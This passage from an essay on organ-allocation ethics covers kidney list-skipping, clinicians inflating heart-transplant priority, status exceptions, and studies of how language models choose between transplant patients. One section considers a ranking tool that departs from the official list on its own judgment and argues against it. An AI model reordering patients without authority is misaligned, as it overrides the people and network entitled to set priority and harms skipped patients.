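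A formal fast route for hard-to-place kidneys has been slower to develop. In July 2025, HRSA objected to one proposal, partly because the computer system couldn't show how long a kidney had been in cold storage when staff first offered it out of sequence (HRSA, 2025). In September the board agreed to allow trials until the end of 2026, but each would need its approval, a time limit and publication (OPTN, 2025). In January 2026 the board discussed letting several hospitals assess a hard-to-place kidney at once, with the final choice still following the ranking (OPTN). By April a working group had drafted criteria for choosing these kidneys, but parts of the wider plan were on hold (OPTN).

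The American Society of Nephrology (2026), which represents kidney specialists, blames the growth in skipping partly on an inefficient matching system and also wants a formal process. A published fast route would let staff still act quickly, which would keep much of what the defenders value, and skipped patients could find out why they were skipped.

### How treatment can raise a heart patient's priority

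In heart allocation, hospitals can influence a patient's ranking without lying. A patient on a temporary pump may rank above someone just as ill who is treated only with drugs, and doctors decide who gets a pump. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient needs one may lean towards using it because it will also get the patient a heart sooner.

In 2016 the network acknowledged that its rules seemed to encourage overuse of intensive treatments, such as high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat (Cardiovascular Business, *Do hospitals have too much control over who receives heart transplants?*). In 2018 it replaced three priority levels with six and made the top ones harder to reach without evidence that the heart was failing to supply the body with enough blood. *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant* (Zhang, Narang and Jasseron, 2024) still called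 the system "susceptible to manipulation".

The risk score that Grace Lyden and colleagues published in October 2026 relies more on blood tests. It uses albumin, bilirubin, sodium, kidney function and a marker of strain on the heart, along with four kinds of device. It separates patients by risk better than the six levels do. The researchers also tested it by rerunning the matching for 45,530 donor hearts. Under the current system, 11.2% of the patients ranked first died within six weeks if they didn't get a transplant. The figure was 15.7% under the new score (HealthDay, 2026) and 23.0% with a single national ranking (UA.News, *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts*). The figures rise because the score is better at putting the patients in most danger first, not because more patients would die.

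The study doesn't estimate how many deaths the score would prevent or how long recipients would live afterwards. According to UA.News, the researchers want more modelling first, partly to check that patients with blood type O would have fair access. Doctors might also be able to manipulate the score, because four of its nine inputs are still treatments. It was trained on records from before it existed, and those records can't show how doctors would behave once their treatment choices affected a patient's score.

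### Exceptions and appeals

A hospital that thinks the six levels understate a patient's danger can ask a regional review board for an exception. Exceptions have grown to about 30–40% of listings, although the 2018 reform was supposed to make them rarer. Boards approve more than 95% of requests, and hospitals win most appeals of the rejections, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*. Patients with exceptions are less likely to die waiting than those who meet the standard criteria, which suggests that many exceptions don't go to the patients in most danger.

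The patient moves up the waiting list as soon as the hospital requests a status exception, and a board reviews the request later. The published version of the study, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, covers 11,508 candidates. The median request took three days to reach a board, and 26.1% of the candidates got a heart before their request reached one. Boards later denied the requests of 174 of these patients. The earlier version of the study counted 115 such patients, who had moved ahead of more than 7,000 potential recipients, or about 60 each (*High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (2025)).

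### Paul's case, openly and covertly

If Haddad requests an exception, he has to give his 20% estimate and explain why pumps don't suit Paul. Paul moves up at once and might get a heart on the second day, before anyone has checked the estimate. Rosa would then lose that heart even if the board later decided Haddad was wrong. He should ask a colleague with no patient on the list to check his figures before he applies. A faster review would protect Rosa better than relying on his conscience.

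If Haddad instead gives Paul an unnecessary pump, Paul risks bleeding and infection. The network sees an accurate record of the pump but not the reason for it. If Haddad is right about the 20%, Paul and Rosa may end up where an exception would have put them, but if he is wrong, nobody can correct him. The network also never learns that its levels don't work for people with stiff hearts, so the next such patient, whose doctor won't use an unnecessary pump, stays in the fourth level. And if the doctors of everyone ahead of Paul do the same, all of these patients will have pumps they didn't need and the order won't change.

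Deception might be defensible if a rule denied a patient equal standing and no honest option was left. But Haddad has an honest option, because the process approves more than 95% of requests.

Now suppose Paul is 25 and in no unusual danger, and Haddad simply thinks hearts should go to whoever would gain the most years. Haddad should let Rosa have the heart until the policy changes. He can't honestly request an exception, because exceptions are for urgency, but he can submit a public comment, publish his argument or try to join the heart committee. He could also refuse to help select patients, as long as a colleague takes over so that his protest doesn't harm patients.

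From outside, some dissent looks the same as medical judgement. Surgeons may decline an organ for a patient who would do better to wait, and *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* tests whether this explains why kidney programmes sometimes pass over several of their own patients to reach one further down the list. The surgeon is exercising medical judgement if each skipped patient is better off waiting, but if the surgeon just prefers the last patient, the refusals amount to a private ranking. Asking the skipped patients whether they would have taken the kidney would help to distinguish the two.

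### Software that ranks or recommends

The people who use a software tool have a legal duty to follow the ranking, and letting the tool depart from it doesn't release them from that duty. Equal treatment matters even more with a tool than with a surgeon, because Haddad can move only one patient at a time, while a tool that 100 hospitals use could make the same unauthorised change at all of them before anyone notices.

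Raz's argument applies to the people who decide whether to rely on the tool. If the tool predicts deaths better than the six levels do, they have a good reason to ask the network to adopt it, but not to let one hospital's copy reorder patients in the meantime, because Rosa's hospital would still be following the official list. Better predictions also wouldn't show how much urgency should count.

A hospital could unintentionally manipulate the ranking if it trained a tool to recommend whichever treatment had led to the best survival. The tool might recommend more heart pumps because patients with pumps got hearts sooner. The hospital should therefore check whether a recommended treatment would still help if it didn't affect the patient's priority.

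The limits on deference also apply to the tool, but they only give it a reason to raise an objection, not to act on it. It could warn that Paul's blood tests don't fit his level and draft an exception request for Haddad to check and sign. If it found a clear error, such as a prediction that cancer lengthens life, it could alert the hospital and the network. It should leave the order of the list alone until someone with the authority to change it does so, and keep a record that Rosa's doctors can inspect.

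## How do AI models choose between patients, and how should they?

Experiments on how AI models choose between patients use invented cases. Typically two patients need one kidney, and the model gets only a few facts about each. Nobody has to check blood types or follow the official list. Such experiments can show which considerations a model favours, but not how well it would allocate organs in a hospital.

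Real uses of AI around transplant decisions are more modest. Bhat (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, lists organ matching and predictions of risk and survival among the benefits that speakers saw in AI, and several speakers stressed that clinicians should oversee it. In two projects, researchers used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to study past decisions, not to choose recipients. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* describes using one to extract 23 facts about patients' circumstances from the notes of people evaluated for liver transplants in San Francisco between 2012 and 2023. In *Examining Transparency in Kidney Transplant Recipient Selection Criteria*, researchers used a model to identify kidney centres' selection criteria and compared its results with a human review.

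A model can affect a decision without making it. If it summarises a candidate's file and puts three missed appointments in the first line, the committee may give them more weight than it otherwise would.

### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the same choices that people had faced in earlier studies. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

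The first test had 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many dependents they had. In nine pairs, only one of these facts differed. The models mostly agreed with the human majority about age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with the human majority when age and drinking differed too.

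The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17% of human answers went to the less popular patient in a pair, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. A hospital should want the same two patients to get the same answer each time, but somebody who sees only the model's answer can't tell whether people would nearly all agree or split almost evenly.

The second test reused the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' work on kidney exchange, which differ in age, drinking and past cancer. All the models agreed with people about the top two profiles and the bottom two. Among the middle four, people tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Several models decided by a single attribute. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible,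 and sometimes preferred a 70-year-old to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a lexical ordering, in which no amount of a lesser consideration can outweigh a greater one. The test can't quite establish that, because each fact had only two possible values. An ordinary allocation score would give the same answers if age had more weight than drinking and cancer combined. To find out whether a model would ever let health outweigh age, researchers would have to compare patients closer in age, perhaps 50 and 52.

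The third test separated easy cases from controversial ones. When every fact favored one patient, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. When some facts favored each patient, most models often chose the patient that a minority of people chose. These models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after a transplant, and less to waiting time. Many models also did not treat having child dependents as making up for a record of serious crimes.

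The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it fairly often across all the pairs, while the models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most, but still much less than people did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

The findings don't show how transplant surgeons would have answered, because the people in the earlier studies had no specified medical training, according to ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026). Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) nevertheless presented the findings as a disagreement between AI and doctors.

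### Training a model on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to make models choose more like people by fine-tuning them, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The examples came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers trained four small models on 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested how well the models predicted each person's other ten.

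| Method | Correct predictions, two options (%) | Correct predictions, with a coin flip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B before fine-tuning | 58.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen-3-14B after fine-tuning | 76.7 | 65.8 |
| Decision tree | 77.6 | 64.4 |

Qwen-3-14B improved the most, but it did no better overall than a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that anybody can inspect. Neither method could have reached 100% accuracy. The language model saw a description of the two patients but not whose choice it had to predict, so if two people disagreed about the same pair, it couldn't predict both choices correctly.

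Before fine-tuning, none of the models flipped a coin to choose between patients. Fine-tuning taught them roughly how often people do so, but not what makes a choice hard. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

### Responsible, but with an equal chance

In August 2026 some of the same researchers reported a very different result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran seven of these both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations.

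The cases came from Chan and colleagues' research on responsibility and kidneys. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while patient B has smoked, drunk heavily, abused drugs or eaten badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. Models in reasoning mode also agreed closely with people about whether B was responsible for the kidney failure.

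The question in a second set of cases was who should get the kidney. B had now stopped the behaviour and was unlikely to relapse, and both patients had the same prospect of recovery and life expectancy.

| | Chose patient A (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6 |
| Models in reasoning mode | 9.4 |
| Other models | 24.7 |

About two-thirds of people gave the kidney to A, 3.2% chose B, and about 29% wanted a random choice. Most models chose at random nearly every time. The models also agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour, rating that statement 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. A rating of 4 is neutral, so people on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it would be unfair, even though most of them chose A.

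Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4-mini were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never chose at random, and GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to B about a fifth of the time. Random choices fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, so some of the models' uniformity came from repeating their earlier answers.

What B could have known also affected the models' answers more than people's. The models assigned B much less responsibility if B had no easy way to learn of the risk, and did much the same for a patient who had been falsely reassured, whether by a person or an AI agent. People's answers hardly changed. The models' approach seems fairer to patients from places where good health information is scarce, but someone who thinks only present need matters would count neither knowledge nor behaviour.

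Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models hold a stable commitment to equal treatment. They examined 279 explanations from cases where a model had rated B highly responsible and still chosen at random, and 97% acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for fairness. This shows that the models connected the two questions, but it is weaker evidence of why they made that choice, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Training that discourages discriminatory answers could have encouraged both the choice and the explanation.

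The random choice is easy to defend, whatever its cause. The patients had equal prospects, so a utilitarian who adds up years of life would rank them equally, and Persad and colleagues' framework uses a lottery for near ties. Only someone who thinks responsibility should count has a reason to prefer A.

### Why the models stopped choosing

Models that almost never chose to flip a coin in the first study chose the random option most of the time in the second. The option's wording doesn't explain the change, because five of the newer models chose it in 79% of cases when it read "decide randomly" and in 74% when it read "flip a coin".

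Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients being compared. In the earlier study, the patients differed in ways that people commonly treat as relevant, such as age and health, so models had some basis for choosing. In the later study, the patients differed only in how much they were to blame, which most models refuse to use.

This explanation is plausible, but some of the earlier pairs differed only in drinking, and the models readily chose the lighter drinker. The explanation can still work if the models took drinking as a sign that the transplant would go worse, a possibility that only the later cases ruled out.

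A further experiment on hip replacements gives this some support. Smoking didn't cause the illness in these cases but could make healing harder. Without its reasoning mode, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose at random when the patients needed a kidney or a lung cancer drug, but in 85% of the hip replacement cases it chose the patient who had never smoked. Most other models changed little, and the average difference between the three treatments wasn't statistically significant.

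The two studies also had only one model in common, Llama 3.3, so part of the change could reflect newer models. To see how a model uses drinking in its choice, researchers could give it the same two patients twice, adding the second time that the drinking won't affect the result of the transplant. If the model then switches to a coin flip, it was using drinking to predict that result.

### Equal shares in front of a committee

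Another study from August 2026 found that AI models leaned towards equality in decisions outside transplantation. For *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 208 cases about rare diseases with the help of GPT-4.1. People with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed the cases. Each case ended in a choice between two defensible actions that served different values: the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, the patient's own wishes, or justice. Eleven models had to pick one action without explaining their choice.

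All 11 models chose justice more often than any other value. They chose it in between 57% and 70% of the cases in which it appeared, while a model with no preference would have chosen it in about half. Most of these choices favoured distributing resources equally rather than giving priority to the patients in greatest need.

However, the label "equal distribution" is broader than it sounds. Zhao and colleagues define it partly by whether an expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A utilitarian might refuse the same therapy in order to treat more people with the money. The result is therefore better evidence that models resist spending a lot on one patient than that they value equality for its own sake.

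Who was making the decision mattered more than which model answered. In the GPT models, the odds of following the patient's own wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. That could be sensible, since patients have more right to decide about their own treatment than about a shared budget. But it means a hospital could get a different recommendation by changing who appears to be asking. The study can't show whether this applies to justice, because nearly all the justice cases involved a committee.

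### A theory nobody chose

These results don't fit a single moral theory. Models gave extra weight to years gained in one experiment, gave equal chances in another and resisted costly treatment in a third. A hospital that asked one of them to recommend a recipient would still be applying a mixture of allocation principles, even if nobody at the hospital or the company that built the model had ever discussed how to allocate organs. When the US lung board changed its weights in 2025, patients could at least find out the new weights and who had voted for them.

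The mixture can also change by accident. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the kidney to the less culpable patient about 33% of the time without its reasoning mode and under 2% of the time with it. An engineer might turn that mode on to get better answers about drug doses without ever learning that it also changed how the tool ranks smokers.

Agreement with the majority doesn't show that a model is right. If every model had given the kidney to patient A, they would have matched two-thirds of the people in one set of studies, most of them from Western countries, on a question that divides philosophers and doctors. Majorities in other surveys have preferred to save non-disabled patients over disabled ones. Comparing models with people is useful for revealing the models' leanings, but somebody then has to judge whether those leanings are acceptable.

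### Applying official policy or copying a population

Hospitals could have their tools apply only official policy. They would then all use the same rule, and a patient who objected would know which body to complain to. The ranking itself doesn't need a language model. *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees* describes the scores that rank liver and lung patients as already automatic. But a tool that only applies policy repeats the policy's mistakes, such as the British liver score's error about cancer. It also has little policy to apply when a committee decides who may join the list. Committees consider factors such as family support, length of sobriety and how well candidates understand their illness, and centres judge these factors differently.

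Developers could instead train the tool to imitate a chosen population, as Dickerson and colleagues did on a small scale. The values would then come from identifiable people, and anyone could test the tool against choices it hadn't seen. But the tool would also learn those people's prejudices and factual errors, and a minority's views could disappear from its answers. A decision tree predicted people's choices about as well as the best language model and is easier to inspect, so a hospital that wants to copy a population has little reason to use a language model.

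### Weighing theories in software

A tool could also give each moral theory a credence and combine the theories' assessments, most simply by choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This method keeps minority views in the calculation and makes the weights visible, but it requires numbers that nobody can measure. Several researchers have proposed ways to make it more cautious.

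Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences to the circumstances. Each theory gets a reliability factor for each option, above 0 and at most 1. The software multiplies the theory's credence by this factor, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a tool has 0.6 credence in benefit and 0.4 in urgency, and has to compare two liver patients, Theo and Gwen. Theo's disease is so rare that the forecast of his benefit gets a factor of only 0.1. The adjusted credences for him are

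benefit: (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4) ≈ 0.13

urgency: 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4) ≈ 0.87.

Gwen's forecast is reliable, so her credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

| Patient | Benefit | Urgency | Total before adjustment | Total after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theo | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Gwen | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The adjustment gives the liver to Gwen. She would come first with any factor below about 0.63, so the result doesn't depend on the exact figure. Szabo and Modgil also offer a more cautious version, which caps each credence at the factor. Theo's credences would then be 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling, and his total would be 3.4.

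It makes sense to be wary of a large benefit that may not happen. But the method changes the weight of benefit, not Theo's benefit score, so doubt about the benefit can raise a patient's total as easily as lower it. If Theo scored 2 for benefit and 9 for urgency, the same doubt would raise his total from 4.8 to 8.1. The method can even reject a patient whom every theory prefers, as Dan and Eva's case showed.

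*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) borrows an idea from finance, where investors look at the average loss in their worst cases. Each decision gets an ethics score that combines its consequences, the intention behind it and the principles it upholds or violates, weighted as the user chooses. Training penalises the model for poor scores in its worst cases, such as the lowest-scoring 5%.

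Suppose two allocation rules each make ten decisions. Under rule X, nine decisions score 8 and one scores 0. Under rule Y, all ten score 6.5.

| | Average of all ten | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Rule Y | 6.5 | 6.5 |

X is better on average, but Y is better if the tool counts only the worst two cases. X is better again if the tool counts at least the worst six. The share of cases to count is therefore a moral choice about how much of the average to sacrifice to avoid disasters.

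Aijaz and colleagues tested the method on university admissions and loans, not on organs. In the admissions test, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.4% when the penalty applied to the worst 5% of cases, but to 58.2% when it applied to every case. They had to decide by hand how the data would count morally. For example, they treated rejection as more serious for applicants with better grades, which is a contestable view about who deserves a place. They accept that such choices could be harder with medical data and would need ethicists.

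The method can also miss decisions that score very badly on one moral theory, because it finds the worst cases by their combined score. With weights of 0.6 for benefit and 0.4 for urgency, a decision that scores 10 for benefit and 0 for urgency gets 6, which looks unremarkable, although someone who believes the sickest patient should come first would call it a disaster. To catch such decisions, the tool would have to look for the worst cases on each theory separately.

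In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) have the people who must approve a system choose the moral theories and rank them, with ties allowed, instead of assigning credences. The software then evaluates each possible outcome in hindsight and picks the plan least likely to leave justified regret. Suppose it gives a liver to a patient with a 60% chance of survival when another patient had an 80% chance. If the first patient dies, regret is justified under the benefit theory, because the greater risk was foreseeable. If the software had chosen the second patient and he had died, regret would not be justified under that theory, because no other choice had offered better odds.

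People may find it easier to rank theories than to put a number on each, but they still have to agree on the ranking. The software also excludes plans that choose at random, partly because Kolker and colleagues think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. So it couldn't hold a lottery between two patients with equal claims, though most of the newer language models did.

### Setting out the disagreement

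Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to copying the public's moral judgments, because this can reproduce the public's biases. He also objects to adding up theories' scores. Weighting theories by credence suits someone who thinks one theory is correct but doesn't know which. Yaacov thinks instead that several conflicting moral positions can be acceptable in the same case, so the conflict would remain even if we knew everything about morality. He also argues that careful discussion can change what people think a case is about, so the weights a system learned beforehand may no longer fit.

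Yaacov proposes a system that collects arguments from many moral perspectives, discards those that fall below a basic moral threshold, and weighs the rest in ordinary language that people can follow. A hospital could use such a system without the final weighing. For Theo and Gwen, it would show that Theo is expected to benefit more, that Gwen's need is more urgent, and that the forecast for Theo is unreliable.

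This would help a committee that is revising a rule, because its members could see a minority's argument instead of an average that hides it. It would be less useful to a surgeon who must quickly decide who gets a liver, because the report doesn't say who should get it. The tool would still influence the decision through which arguments it left out and how it ordered the rest. Yaacov's paper describes a framework and doesn't yet offer evidence about how well people decide using it.

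### Referring the choice to people

Instead of choosing, the tool could refer the case to a committee, whose members can explain their decision and respond to an appeal. But they may be tired, inconsistent or attached to one of the patients, and referring the case to them doesn't correct that.

The tool would also have to recognise which cases to refer. A language model's own hesitation is a poor guide, since the fine-tuned models hesitated in the wrong cases. A fixed rule would be more reliable, such as referring any case where the ranking changes within the range of weights that the hospital's committee considers reasonable. With their original scores, Theo ranks above Gwen only if benefit has a weight above 0.5. If the committee's range were 0.4 to 0.7, the tool should refer the case. If the range were 0.55 to 0.7, Theo would rank higher at every weight and the tool could report that result.

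This test works only if the committee has set the range in advance and included every theory it takes seriously. A wide range sends many cases back to people, often when they have the least time to think. If the same kind of case keeps coming back, the committee should discuss it during the day and ask the network to add the answer to its policy.
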